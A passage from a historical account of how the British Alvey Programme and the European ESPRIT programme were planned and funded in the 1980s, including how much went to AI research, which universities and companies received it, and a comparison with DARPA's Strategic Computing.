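Ministers objected to the 90 per cent rate. They feared that a company risking only a tenth of the cost would not care enough about the results, and officials expected large firms to find ways of claiming the higher rate. The Treasury would accept an average of 60 per cent for industry. By one official's account, Thatcher refused to go above 50 per cent, even for small companies.

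The Budget of March 1983 did not mention Alvey. By then Thatcher was considering who would run the programme, and she wanted a very small staff. The government tried to recruit a director from the electronics industry, failed, and appointed Oakley. Jenkin announced the programme on 28 April, about a year after the committee started work.

AI had lost its leading place in the programme, but its researchers had used the delay to prepare, and they were the first to have a detailed plan for spending their share. While the report was with the Cabinet Office, SERC and the Department of Industry set up a study group under Taylor to plan the IKBS work. Its members included Kowalski, James Howe of Edinburgh, Aaron Sloman of Sussex and Karen Sparck Jones of Cambridge. The group published its plan in August 1983, two months after Oakley's office opened. The plans for software engineering and VLSI followed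 in November and December, and the one for the man-machine interface took another year.

### Who paid the £200 million

Universities were to do £50 million of the research, and the government would pay for all of it. Industry would do the other £300 million and pay half. The public share was therefore £200 million. It would have been £230 million if ministers had agreed to pay an average of 60 per cent of industry's costs. In the debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Bruce of Donington put the reduction at about £34 million, based on the committee's figure of two-thirds. Lord Trefgarne replied for the government that the amount of research would not change. That was true only if companies paid the difference. Large firms did, but few small ones took part in the programme.

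Three departments split the public cost. Ringrose lists the proposed contributions as £90 million from the Department of Industry, £60 million from the Ministry of Defence and £50 million from SERC. In another version of the settlement, the Ministry of Defence would pay £40 million, leaving the Department of Industry with about £110 million if SERC's share stayed the same. The two versions may describe different stages of the negotiation. Jenkin announced no figures for individual departments, saying only that the Department of Industry would pay the most.

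Each contributor also had something to gain. The Ministry of Defence could get its chip research done for half what it would have spent alone. SERC could support fields it had planned to cut, and the Department of Industry gained a large programme that suited its ministers' principles. Jenkin added that the programme would "not add to existing allocations" for the period covered by the government's current spending plans. The departments had negotiated the money in the autumn of 1982, so their allocations may already have included some of it. The rest would have to come from work they had intended to support in other ways. It is therefore uncertain how much of the £200 million was new.

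### What Japan changed

Alvey is usually described as a reply to Japan. Archives Hub's *Alvey Programme*, a catalogue entry for the programme's papers, calls it a "direct response", as did Flowers in 1984. The Alvey Committee said the Fifth Generation project was the catalyst for the committee's formation. But Ostler, who later worked in the directorate that succeeded Alvey's, thought the insider history showed there was more to the programme than panic over the Tokyo conference.

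The dates support him. The lobbying for IKBS and the idea of a national programme both came before the British team left for Tokyo, and the companies were already preparing ESPRIT.

Japan's announcement made the greatest difference to the size of the programme and to the standing of AI within it. Until October 1981, both the AI researchers and Clarke's committee were asking for money from a council that wanted to spend less on their area. The Tokyo conference brought in the Department of Industry and gave Baker a reason to gather the company heads. It also explains why the Abingdon workshop, which had begun as an attempt to save a research budget, focused on AI. Japan's influence weakened once the Alvey Committee took over. By the time Thatcher approved the plan, rivalry among British firms and the government's dislike of subsidies had had more influence than Japan on how the money would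 be divided.

The British planners also partly misunderstood the Japanese project they were responding to. Oakley believed that IKBS was the leading part of the Fifth Generation project. Ostler pointed out that the project was most advanced in computer design and logic programming, and that IKBS was one possible use of the results. In the Lords debate recorded in Hansard, Flowers complained that the Alvey planners had supported declarative languages, the family that includes Prolog, only within IKBS. Japan had made these languages central, and Flowers believed British university groups were still ahead of the Japanese in developing them.

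Without Japan, Clarke and Thomas would probably still have asked for a national programme, though a smaller one. The chip makers could also have turned to ESPRIT and the Ministry of Defence. AI researchers had no comparable alternative. They were mainly in universities, no large British company depended on their work, and the council they relied on had spent most of a decade avoiding a major commitment to the field. They had made their case to SERC before the Tokyo conference, but Japan's decision to build a national project around AI was probably what persuaded the Department of Industry to pay for AI research.

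## How European firms and the Commission built ESPRIT

The plan for ESPRIT came from the European Commission, the executive of the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union). The Commission could propose a research programme, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, had to approve it. By the early 1980s the case for acting was easy to make, because eight out of ten computers sold in Europe came from the United States and Europe made only 13 per cent of the world's chips. But for most of the previous decade ministers had preferred to support their own countries' firms.

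### Why Davignon went to the firms first

In 1976 the Commission proposed a Community computing programme, but after long delays the Council approved a much smaller one. Salén and Ballor (2026) explain why in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, using the archive of Étienne Davignon, the Belgian commissioner for industry. France and Germany attacked the plan because it would compete with their national programmes. Governments could also veto Community spending on technologies in which their own firms were ahead, and support it only where those firms were behind. Three committees of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had hardly consulted the industry.

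Davignon therefore approached the companies that these governments were trying to protect. In 1979 he wrote to the heads of Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, GEC and the French group CGE, asking them to help him think about a Community policy. He also consulted Jacques Maisonrouge, the president of IBM Europe, who suggested copying the US Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, because senior people would be more likely to attend a flexible forum in which they could take the initiative. Davignon liked the idea but left IBM out. IBM was ten times the size of its nearest competitor in the European computer market, and the European firms wanted to reduce its dominance.

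The companies had influence with their governments and engineers who could write a technical plan, which the Commission's small staff could not do alone. Davignon had dealt with the collapse of the European steel industry and wanted to prevent a similar collapse in electronics, according to *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992), which is based partly on interviews with officials and executives.

Davignon kept asking governments for money, and their response shows why he needed allies. The Commission sent national leaders a strategy paper in November 1979, and in July 1980 it asked for 100 million units of account over four years for research on making chips. The Council approved the programme in November 1981 with a budget of only 40 million ECU.

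### The Big 12 Round Table

Sandholtz dates the first joint meeting, attended by senior people from ten companies, to February 1980 and the round table of twelve to late 1981. But Salén and Ballor date the regular meetings of all twelve chief executives to early 1980. The group became known as the Big 12 Round Table. Lord Kings Norton, who had chaired an inquiry into ESPRIT, told the House of Lords that it had three members each from Britain, France and Germany, two from Italy and one from the Netherlands (UK Parliament, 1985). The British members were GEC, Plessey and ICL. Together the twelve earned about 70 per cent of the European industry's revenue.

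In early 1981 the round table set up a joint planning exercise, but the firms were still not committed to a large programme. At a meeting late that year, Davignon told them that if they wanted to work together, he would find the money. After discussing it, they formed a steering committee at a second meeting. The committee chose the main subjects and appointed a panel of experts for each. The panels had started work by spring 1982.

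About a hundred engineers took part at first, and the number eventually grew to 400 from industry and 150 from universities and research laboratories. André Danzin, an adviser to the Commission, described the scientists' openness as an "intellectual striptease", and some executives worried about what their staff were giving away. One executive told Sandholtz about a day of meetings at his company's offices, where each firm took a room and the others went from room to room, working in pairs to find projects they could share. Many of the projects they found became the first ESPRIT projects.

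The Commission sent the Council an outline of ESPRIT on 25 May 1982 and a detailed proposal for a one-year pilot phase in August. The twelve firms had designed fifteen of the sixteen projects, and the Commission added one to help participants communicate. It assured ministers that approving the pilot would not commit them to anything more. The Council approved the pilot on 21 December, with the Community providing 11.5 million ECU and the firms matching it.

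The Commission then opened the pilot to other applicants, against the wishes of the twelve companies. They argued that only they were large enough to do the research and train people, and dismissed small firms as "poachers". Davignon insisted on judging proposals by their technical merit. The Commission received more than 200 and chose 38. The twelve still took about 70 per cent of the money, because they had written the plan and had suitable projects ready. Robb Wilmot, who ran ICL, suspected that about half the members of the round table had come only for the funding.

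### The dispute over the main programme

On 2 June 1983 the Commission proposed the first five years of a ten-year programme. It quoted a letter in which the twelve firms warned Davignon that most of Europe's information technology industry could disappear within a few years without a large cooperative programme. Sandholtz concludes that ESPRIT succeeded because the companies, not the Commission, persuaded the governments. The Commission had paid for many studies of its own, but kept quiet about them so that the firms could present the plan as theirs. The three French firms took a common position to their ministry. Derek Roberts of GEC, who had represented the chip makers on the Alvey Committee, supported ESPRIT in Britain.

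All ten member states had accepted the programme's content by the summer of 1983, but not its cost. On 26 October the French minister Jean Auroux, standing in for a colleague, proposed cutting the Community's contribution from 750 million to 400 million ECU. His officials had briefed him on a policy that President Mitterrand's government was abandoning, and France withdrew its objection ten days later. Britain and Germany held out longer because they wanted the Athens summit in December to settle a wider dispute about the Community's budget first, but the summit failed.

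Davignon travelled to London and Bonn to find a compromise. Germany would accept ESPRIT if the Commission kept all its research spending below 600 million ECU a year for the next two years. The Council approved the programme on 28 February 1984 with the full 750 million. As with Alvey, not all of this money added to public research spending. ESPRIT had priority within a fixed total, which left less for other new Community projects.

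### Budget and rules

The first phase had a budget of 1.5 billion ECU over five years, half from the Community and half from the participants. In special cases, universities and small firms could receive more than half their costs. According to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, an entry in the Commission's CORDIS research database, every project needed independent industrial partners from at least two member states. A university group working on AI could therefore take part only if it found companies in different countries that wanted the same research.

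The work also had to be pre-competitive. The legislation defined this as research five to ten years from commercial use, but a Commission official described it more loosely to Sandholtz as "anything two companies are willing to do together." The restriction had a legal as well as a commercial purpose. The Community's founding treaty did not authorise the Commission to run an industrial policy, so a programme that helped particular firms sell products would have caused constitutional trouble.

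Belgium and other small countries feared that the largest companies would take all the money. The Council therefore reserved a quarter of it for smaller projects, eventually defined as those costing less than 5 million ECU. In each round, outside experts first judged the technical part of a proposal without knowing who had submitted it. Commission staff and experts then assessed the partners, and a committee of government representatives gave final approval. Partners in a project had equal rights to use its results, and participants in other ESPRIT projects had privileged access to any results they needed for their own ESPRIT work.

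ESPRIT was a large programme for the Community but a small part of its biggest participants' research. Lord Kearton said in the Lords debate that it made up less than a tenth of the large organisations' advanced research, and that advanced research was a tenth of all their research.

The Commission planned the work in five areas. The figures below are the years of staff time planned for each. Sandholtz took them from a French newspaper report of February 1984.

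| Research area | Purpose | Planned person-years over five years | Share of total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Advanced information processing | To move from processing data to processing knowledge | 1,695 | 23.5% |
| Advanced microelectronics | To design, make and test very fast, complex chips | 1,670 | 23.2% |
| Office systems | To support varied, non-routine office work | 1,450 | 20.1% |
| Software technology | To make software production more systematic | 1,440 | 20.0% |
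| Computer-integrated manufacture | To connect computers across all stages of production | 944 | 13.1% |
| Total | | 7,199 | 100% |

### Where AI fitted in

Most of the AI research came under advanced information processing, the largest area by planned staff time. The Commission expected it to grow from 140 person-years in the first year to 441 in each of the last two. If a year's work had cost the same in every area, advanced information processing would have received about 350 million ECU, half of it from the Community. It probably received less, because chip research needs expensive equipment.

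The area was also much broader than AI. A list read out in the Lords debate included new computer designs, data storage, peripheral equipment and signal processing, as well as "knowledge engineering", which meant collecting an expert's knowledge and putting it into a program. Some projects improved the logic programming languages that AI researchers used. This area's AI work therefore made up at most a quarter of the programme. The comparison with Alvey, where IKBS research received about 7 per cent of the planned budget, is loose because Alvey placed some AI-related subjects under other headings.

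The first phase committed its money faster than planned, and the Commission asked to start the second in 1987 instead of 1989. The companies supported a second phase of 30,000 person-years, about three times as large as the first. But the Commission had made ESPRIT part of a single plan for all Community research, and Britain and Germany wanted to cut the plan's total budget. Ministers settled that dispute in September 1987, and the Council of the European Communities made the legal decision on the second phase in its *Council Decision of 11 April 1988 concerning the European strategic programme* (1988).

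For AI, the most important change was a separate section for basic research. CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)* lists the section's subjects as AI and cognitive science (the study of how minds process information), molecular electronics, advanced system design, and the use of solid-state physics in computing. Universities could now recover all the extra costs of taking part. Projects still needed two independent partners from different member states, but the entry no longer specifies that they must be firms.

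These changes suited AI researchers, who worked mainly in universities. They also made AI a named part of the programme, although its applied research now shared an area with software. In 1972 Lighthill had expected AI to split between engineering and the study of the mind, but the Community was now funding basic research that connected the two.

### Whether ESPRIT answered the Fifth Generation project

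The Tokyo conference cannot explain why ESPRIT began, because the heads of Europe's largest electronics firms had begun meeting at least twenty months before the conference and had started joint planning earlier in 1981. Treleaven, who later advised the Commission, gave the conference the credit for ESPRIT and wrote that companies and universities in different countries had almost no contact before it, which may have been true of universities.

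Japan nevertheless influenced ESPRIT from the start, through its success with chips. In July 1980 Davignon told executives that Japan had caught up with American chip technology in only four years, and that its government had spent less than European governments combined. MITI's VLSI project ran during those years. Commission staff wanted to copy what they saw as the project's method, in which companies shared early research and then competed to sell products. In February 1983 one of them wrote an internal memorandum titled "ESPRIT: HOW MITI WOULD DO IT!", which recommended clear property rights to protect the results from foreign competitors.

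The Fifth Generation project became part of the argument later. By the end of 1981 a Commission official was describing it as an acute challenge to European firms, many of which depended on Japanese technology. The August 1982 proposal for the pilot phase cited it as a competitor in office automation.

It may also have made AI more prominent in ESPRIT. The chip programme that the Commission proposed in 1980 covered circuit design and manufacturing. Advanced computing appeared in the plan that the firms and the Commission agreed after the Tokyo conference, and its stated purpose was close to the Japanese planners' "knowledge information processing". This evidence is only circumstantial, because the Commission had also begun studying long-term research needs in data processing in 1980. It suggests some connection, but ESPRIT was not a reply to Tokyo.

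### What ESPRIT and Alvey took from each other

ESPRIT and Alvey were so alike that Lord Bruce of Donington, in the 1985 debate, called their objectives almost the same and wanted Britain to spend its money on Alvey instead. ESPRIT was planned before Alvey, but the British government approved Alvey ten months before the Council approved the first phase of ESPRIT. This is presumably why some writers have treated Alvey as the template for ESPRIT.

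| Step | ESPRIT | Alvey |
|---|---|---|
| First planning meeting | Companies, February 1980 | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 |
| Plan presented | Outline, May 1982; pilot proposal, August 1982 | Committee's report, September 1982 |
| First money approved | Pilot phase, December 1982 | Full programme, April 1983 |
| Full programme approved | First phase, February 1984 | April 1983 |

When the Commission sent its outline to the Council in May 1982, the Alvey Committee was about two months old. In a written answer of 12 July, the minister John Butcher said he expected the committee's report later that summer (UK Parliament, 1982). By then the ESPRIT panels had been preparing detailed plans for months. These dates fit the evidence that the British chip makers adapted a plan they had helped write for ESPRIT.

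The Commission had also proposed, before the Alvey Committee reported, that companies match its money in ESPRIT's pilot phase. But Thatcher's dislike of subsidies is enough to explain why Alvey ended up with the same rule.

ESPRIT resembled Alvey largely because some of the same people worked on both. Sandholtz found that roughly the same people who represented GEC, Plessey and ICL in ESPRIT also dealt with the Alvey Committee. Brian Oakley, Alvey's director, also sat on the committee through which governments supervised ESPRIT, and used that position to limit overlap between the two programmes.

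ESPRIT later borrowed from Alvey. In October 1985 the board reviewing ESPRIT praised the British programme's flexibility, demonstration projects and better communication between participants, and recommended that ESPRIT follow these examples. The Commission's plan for the second phase included a few large projects that would combine results from different fields in working applications, much as Alvey's demonstration projects were meant to.

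## Which research groups received the money

The fullest accounts of where the new money went come from Britain. For his doctoral thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, Keliher (1987) studied the Alvey Programme while it was still running. He interviewed 61 people and obtained provisional estimates of what each leading university and company had received. The estimates differ between his tables by less than £100,000 for universities, but by about £2 million for a few chip makers.

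### The universities with the most AI projects

IKBS, the part of Alvey that funded AI, had 103 projects, more than any other part of the programme. Universities ran 49 of them on their own, though most of these had an "uncle", a company that followed the work without being a full partner. Companies and universities ran another 47 together, and companies ran the remaining seven. 46 companies and 36 universities and polytechnics took part, but 25 of the companies joined only one project.

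| University | IKBS projects | Alvey funding for IKBS (£ million) | Average per project (£) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imperial College | 18 | 2.17 | 121,000 |
| Edinburgh | 14 | 1.39 | 99,000 |
| Sussex | 10 | 0.63 | 63,000 |
| Cambridge | 8 | 0.53 | 66,000 |
| Manchester | 6 | 1.34 | 223,000 |
| Strathclyde | 6 | 0.81 | 135,000 |

Imperial had the most projects and received the most money. Manchester and Strathclyde had fewer projects than Sussex and Cambridge but received more money, because their projects were larger. Manchester's main advantage was probably Flagship, a £16 million project with ICL, Plessey and Imperial to build a parallel computer. It was the most expensive project in the programme.

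The four universities with the most projects all had core groups in AI, meaning groups that had kept senior staff, students and working software through the lean years. They had no national AI programme to fund them during that time, and each found the money in a different way.

### How the core groups had lasted

AI research at Edinburgh survived several reorganisations. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* traces it to a small group that Donald Michie established in 1963 and lists the units that followed under different names. James Howe headed the Department of Artificial Intelligence for many years. Michie held a chair of machine intelligence from 1967 to 1985, according to the biographical note in Michie (1986), *On Machine Intelligence*. These posts mattered because British universities paid permanent staff from general funds. If the research council refused a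 professor a grant for assistants or a computer, the professor kept the job and could apply again.

Edinburgh also had software that AI groups abroad adopted. In the second half of the 1970s, David Warren and his colleagues wrote a fast version of Prolog for the DEC-10, the American computer Edinburgh had been asking for when Lighthill wrote his report. So when Japan chose logic programming for the Fifth Generation project, Edinburgh already had people who knew how to make Prolog run well.

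Robert Kowalski moved from Edinburgh to Imperial College's computing department in the mid-1970s. There he could present logic programming as a new way to write software, which any computer scientist might study, without having to defend AI as a field. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, whose work influenced ICOT's programming language, were in the same department.

Imperial also benefited from the research council's Distributed Computing Systems programme, which started in 1977 and paid for research on making many processors or computers work together. The council funded this as computer science, but much of it was what the Fifth Generation planners later wanted. Imperial designed a parallel machine called ALICE, and Manchester built one in which each instruction ran as soon as its data arrived. Flagship brought the two universities together with ICL, so part of Alvey's AI money continued research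 that the council had already funded.

Sussex relied more on teaching. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher, and his colleagues taught AI alongside philosophy, psychology and linguistics, which gave them students and posts that did not depend on AI grants. The programming tools they wrote for those students led to POPLOG, a system that let programmers combine Prolog with other languages. Systems Designers Limited (SDL) sold it around the world, and more than 600 sites eventually held licences. Alvey then funded two joint projects between Sussex and SDL, costing more than £280,000, to improve it. Keliher cites them as an example of Alvey paying to refine an existing product, when the programme was meant to support research at an earlier stage.

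Cambridge's AI work was part of the Computer Laboratory, which Roger Needham ran. Karen Sparck Jones worked there on language and on methods for finding documents, which interested people well outside AI. She spent decades on short-term contracts, so a group could last without giving all its leading researchers permanent posts, though this was hard on them.

### The people who wrote the plan

Imperial, Edinburgh, Sussex and Cambridge each had a researcher in the study group that planned the IKBS programme in 1983. They later became the four institutions with the most IKBS projects.

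Alvey's staff used the plan to decide which applications to consider. This was clearest in software engineering, where the plan hardly mentioned databases. One official told Keliher he warned applicants that a proposal on large databases would not get through, and applicants usually took the advice. A member of the Alvey Committee thought this was a misreading. He said the committee had left some subjects out because they needed no special help, and had never meant to reduce their funding.

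The Alvey Committee had given IKBS very broad aims, such as promoting research "in all aspects" of the subject, which left the academics a great deal to decide. Keliher concluded that because academics and SERC staff had written most of the strategy, it favoured research that universities were already doing or had already proposed. Some of the people he interviewed said that in Alvey's early days the directorate also approved projects in the order they arrived. That helped groups with a proposal ready, because a new group would have taken months to prepare one.

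Academics from the leading groups kept their influence after the plan was finished. In mid-1985, five of the twelve members of the committee that advised on IKBS were academics, and Edinburgh and Imperial each had a seat. Twelve of the 21 people who served on SERC's Information Engineering Committee in 1983 and 1984 also sat on Alvey committees. The SERC committee reviewed each year how Alvey had spent SERC's money, so many of its members were reviewing a programme they had helped to run.

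It would have been hard to plan a British AI programme without the people who had kept the subject going, though this arrangement looks like a closed circle. The directorate also turned down many applicants. By mid-1985 it had approved 72 of the 158 applications it had received for research on the main IKBS themes. These totals do not show whether applications from committee members' universities did better than the rest.

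A seat on the IKBS advisory committee also did not guarantee a large grant. Sussex had helped to write the plan and won ten projects, but it received less than half as much money as Manchester received for six. ICL received £4.9 million for IKBS, more than any other company or university, without a seat on the advisory committee, although it had been represented on the Alvey Committee.

### What Alvey spent on AI

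The Alvey Committee cut the proposed budget for IKBS research to £26 million, but spending on IKBS later reached almost twice that. Keliher's totals for June 1987 include both public money and the contribution companies were supposed to make.

| Part of the programme | Planned, 1982 (£ million) | Total by June 1987 (£ million) | Government share (£ million) | Industry share (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
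| Chips and chip design | 115 | 132 | 74 | 58 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 54 | 33 | 21 |
| IKBS | 26 | 51 | 33 | 18 |
| Man-machine interface | 44 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Large demonstration projects | 58 | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Communications | 19 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Education | 20 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Total | 352 | 333 | 202 | 131 |

IKBS's share of the total therefore rose from about 7 to 15 per cent. One of Keliher's sources suggested that IKBS had received money intended for AI work in the demonstration projects. This could explain part of the increase, since the demonstration projects spent £15 million less than planned and IKBS spent £25 million more. The industry figures are less reliable than the public ones because they are based on the assumption that companies matched every pound they received, which Keliher found no way to check.

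Published totals for public spending on IKBS range from £32.9 million to £43.3 million, mainly because they count different things. David Thomas, who directed the IKBS programme, gave the highest figure at Alvey's 1986 conference. It consisted of £32.6 million for projects, £1.9 million for "awareness" (telling companies about AI and training their staff), £6.3 million for infrastructure and £2.5 million for management. The official total for April 1986 excluded infrastructure and management and came to £33.9 million, close to Thomas's £34.5 million for projects and awareness.

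Officials at the 1987 conference put the total at £34.7 million. A confidential Alvey report of June 1987 gave £32.9 million. Nearly all of the difference was in a category called research systems, listed at £7.9 million in the report and £9.6 million at the conference. Keliher does not explain the change. A fair estimate of the public cost is £33 million to £35 million for projects and training, plus about £9 million for running the programme and providing facilities for researchers.

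Although IKBS was Alvey's AI programme, about half of the smaller total, £16.9 million, went on new kinds of computer, including Flagship, to run AI programs. Logic programming had its own £3.7 million budget line, and projects to demonstrate AI in use received £3.1 million.

Keliher's industry figures also allow a rough estimate of what universities received. If firms contributed £18 million and matched all the public money except SERC's, then about £15 million of the £33 million in public money came from SERC and went mainly to universities. The core groups at Imperial, Edinburgh, Sussex and Cambridge did well, receiving £4.7 million between them, but this was less than a third of SERC's share, and most of the academic money for IKBS went to other universities.

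### Where SERC found its share

The Alvey Committee had set aside £50 million for university research across the whole programme, but SERC awarded almost £70 million. SERC's grants for information technology rose from £23.6 million in the financial year 1981-82 to £71.5 million in 1985-86, of which Alvey provided £40.2 million. That year, SERC gave more to information technology than to astronomy, biology, chemistry and environmental research combined.

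Part of this funding came from cuts to other research. The Advisory Board for the Research Councils provided £37.5 million of the original £50 million by taking money from other councils. One person told Keliher that the agricultural council had seriously cut its research on new strains of raspberry. SERC found the remaining £12.5 million by spending less on high-energy physics and astronomy.

When the universities needed more money, inflation adjustments added £3.6 million, and the Department of Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Defence transferred another £6.4 million. SERC took the last £8.5 million from its boards' unspent money. Keliher thought that researchers in underfunded fields would have been bitter to learn of this.

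### Loughborough and the value of industrial partners

Loughborough had never been a leading AI centre, but it ranked fourth among universities for Alvey grants as a whole. The amounts below, in millions of pounds, come from Keliher's figures up to 1987.

| University | Chips | Software engineering | IKBS | Man-machine interface | Demonstrations and networks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
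| Edinburgh | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Imperial College | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Manchester | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | | 3.9 |
| Loughborough | 0.4 | | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Cambridge | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| University College London | 0.1 | | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Oxford | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | | 2.3 |
| York | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | | | 2.2 |
| Strathclyde | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | | 2.0 |
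| Surrey | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Loughborough got less than a tenth of its money from IKBS and the largest share from work on demonstrations and networks. Alvey invited large companies to propose the demonstrations, so a university could take part only if a company wanted it as a partner. Alvey received 22 proposals and at first chose four, three of which had Loughborough as a partner. The project with Racal was to give people on the move access to computers by radio, the one with GEC was to connect a product's design with its manufacture, and the one with Plessey was to build a word processor that took dictation.

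Surrey reached the top ten the same way. It joined Racal's project and one led by ICL that aimed to help staff apply the rules on social security benefits. Half of its Alvey money came from the demonstrations.

Loughborough already had experience in the research it did for Alvey, however. It had a well-established research centre on how people use computers, which Alvey funded under the heading "man-machine interface". It had also taken part in Project Universe, which linked computers at several sites by satellite and was part of the council's Distributed Computing Systems programme. The Alvey project Unison later continued that work, with Loughborough and Cambridge among the partners. Loughborough had kept expertise through the 1970s as well, but in subjects where companies were more willing to work with it.

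Edinburgh's first place also owed a good deal to subjects other than AI. Only about a quarter of its £5.3 million was for IKBS. Edinburgh received slightly more for chips, where it ranked first among universities, and a similar amount for the demonstrations. Without its IKBS money, it would still have come third in the table. Sussex, whose strength was mainly in AI, did not make the top ten.

### The chip makers' share

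The largest sums went to companies, especially chip makers. GEC received almost £19 million from the whole programme and Plessey £15.6 million. Together they received more than the ten leading universities, which shared just under £32 million.

| Company | Total from Alvey (£ million) | Chips (£ million) | IKBS (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GEC | Almost 19 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Plessey | 15.6 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
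| ICL | 11.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| British Telecom | 10.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Ferranti | 8.2 | 7.7 | None listed |

The government spent more than twice as much on chips as on IKBS, and a larger share of the chip money went to companies. By the same rough calculation, universities received about 45 per cent of the public money for IKBS but only 22 per cent of that for chips. Chip research needed expensive equipment, and only five or six British companies could do much of it.

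These companies also benefited from being established. Six complete methods of making chips already existed in some form before the programme began, and the firms disagreed about which was best. Alvey funded all six, at a total cost of about £32 million. Staff from GEC and Plessey sat on the board that made the final decisions.

Ferranti's £7 million project was the most controversial. The company's chip technology had once held 30 per cent of its world market, but by the mid-1980s its share had fallen to about 3 per cent, and executives at other companies told Keliher that the technology had no future. Several people thought that Ferranti had received the money only because its rivals had. An Alvey official disagreed, saying that Ferranti's chips went into power drills and toys, whereas GEC and Plessey worked mainly for the Ministry of Defence and had a poor record of making their technology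 available to others. Most of the critics worked for firms that wanted the same money, but Ferranti was the only company to receive a project of this kind without a partner, which suggests that Alvey relaxed its rules to include it.

Military customers strengthened the chip makers' position. Keliher read the project descriptions and estimated that half of Alvey's spending on chips was wholly or mainly relevant to defence, compared with a tenth of its spending on IKBS. He called these figures rough, but they are plausible because the Ministry of Defence supplied the staff who managed Alvey's chip research.

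AI had few comparable supporters in business. In November 1984 Brian Oakley, Alvey's director, worried that companies were doing too little IKBS research to complete "a decent programme". More firms joined later. British Aerospace, GEC and Plessey worked with Queen Mary College on a £1.25 million project to help computers interpret moving images, and Westland Helicopters joined a £1.4 million project to monitor the condition of gearboxes.

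Some university grants also helped companies. SERC paid the whole cost of academic research, so a firm with university partners got the work of their staff and students for free. Keliher thought this was in many ways a disguised subsidy. It also made the dependence between universities and their industrial partners partly mutual.

### DARPA's old centres and its new contractors

In the United States, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford had an easier start than the British groups. Their DARPA funding had hardly fallen in the 1970s, so they entered the 1980s with large laboratories, and Strategic Computing gave them more work.

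Carnegie Mellon had perhaps the widest range of work. It developed vision programs for driverless vehicles, built a fast parallel computer called Warp and returned to speech recognition on a larger scale. Raj Reddy's group, which had built HARPY, was still there when DARPA decided to pay for speech research again. SRI, which had suffered most from the cuts, also won new work in speech and vision.

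Some of MIT's and Stanford's influence reached the programme through new companies. Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors, while he was a student at MIT's AI laboratory. He helped found Thinking Machines to build it, and DARPA became the company's most important early supporter. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had helped start Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which both received contracts for expert system tools. Industry received 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's money, but some of that went to companies that grew out of the old university centres, so the figure understates the centres' importance.

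DARPA also opened parts of the programme to competition by publishing calls for proposals in several fields. Ohio State University and the University of Massachusetts won work on expert systems. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract to build the driverless land vehicle although it had little experience of AI. It used vision software from the University of Maryland for the first road tests.

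Maryland was new among DARPA's leading contractors, but Azriel Rosenfeld had studied computer vision there since the 1960s. Competition brought in more universities, but those that succeeded usually had a group that already knew the subject. Martin Marietta instead offered the ability to assemble a large system and manage subcontractors, and it got the AI it needed from universities.

### ESPRIT's academic partners

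Universities had less freedom in ESPRIT because they could join its first phase only with industrial partners. The twelve companies that designed the programme therefore strongly influenced which academic groups joined.

Within these limits, the rules could help universities that were not among the established centres of AI. The University of Amsterdam, for example, became a leading partner in KADS, a project to find a systematic way of collecting an expert's knowledge and turning it into a computer program. The British company STC was also a partner. Such a university could get funding even if its own government had no AI programme, provided it had a method that firms could use.

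British groups could apply to both Alvey and ESPRIT. According to Keliher, Alvey's staff spent more and more of their time coordinating Britain's role in ESPRIT and helping firms apply. A university already working with a company in Alvey therefore had a useful contact when that company looked for academics to join a European project.

ESPRIT's second phase suited the older AI groups better because, from 1988, they could join its basic research projects without industrial partners. Before then, a European AI group without an industrial partner had to seek funding from its own government, and in Britain the Alvey programme was coming to an end. Kowalski's group at Imperial coordinated one of the ESPRIT projects, COMPULOG, which brought together logic programming researchers from several countries.

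### The researchers who gained little

Michie believed the revival had left out the central part of AI. In his reply to Lam, he called that part "frozen" and gave machine learning as his main example.

The way Alvey organised its AI research gives his complaint some support. IKBS had five research clubs where people from different projects met, covering knowledge-based systems, logic programming, parallel computers, vision, and speech and language. Machine learning had no club, so its researchers would have had to fit their work under one of these subjects, most naturally knowledge-based systems. Neural networks, which were about to make a comeback, had no club either.

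But "frozen" was too strong, because Alvey supported vision and language, which both belonged to the middle ground that Lighthill had attacked. In addition to the IKBS projects, Alvey had a programme on the man-machine interface, which spent £9.4 million on images, £4.5 million on speech and £11.1 million on the design of computers for human users. The design work gave psychologists a larger part in computing research. Michie was right that his own subject was in a weak position, but he overestimated how much of AI it represented.

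Michie had left Edinburgh by then. In June 1983 he, Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which grew out of his research unit at Edinburgh. It did research for large companies in Europe, the United States and Japan, and sold training, consultancy and information services. This let Michie continue his work while depending less on the research council.

The institute also provided some of Alvey's training. Under a "journeyman" scheme, companies sent employees to the Turing Institute or Imperial College for six months to learn AI by working on a problem that mattered to their employer. By May 1987, 36 people from 29 organisations had completed the course. The institute worked closely with Strathclyde University, which received £0.8 million for IKBS, though some of that may have been for research unconnected with Michie. The institute closed in 1994.

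## What limited how fast the new money could be used

SERC tripled its annual grants for information technology between 1981-82 and 1985-86. Its grants for physics, biology and chemistry hardly changed in cash terms, so inflation reduced their value each year. Keliher took the figures below, in millions of pounds, from SERC's annual reports.

| Subject | 1981-82 | 1982-83 | 1983-84 | 1984-85 | 1985-86 |
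|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Information technology | 23.6 | 28.5 | 34.1 | 50.5 | 71.5 |
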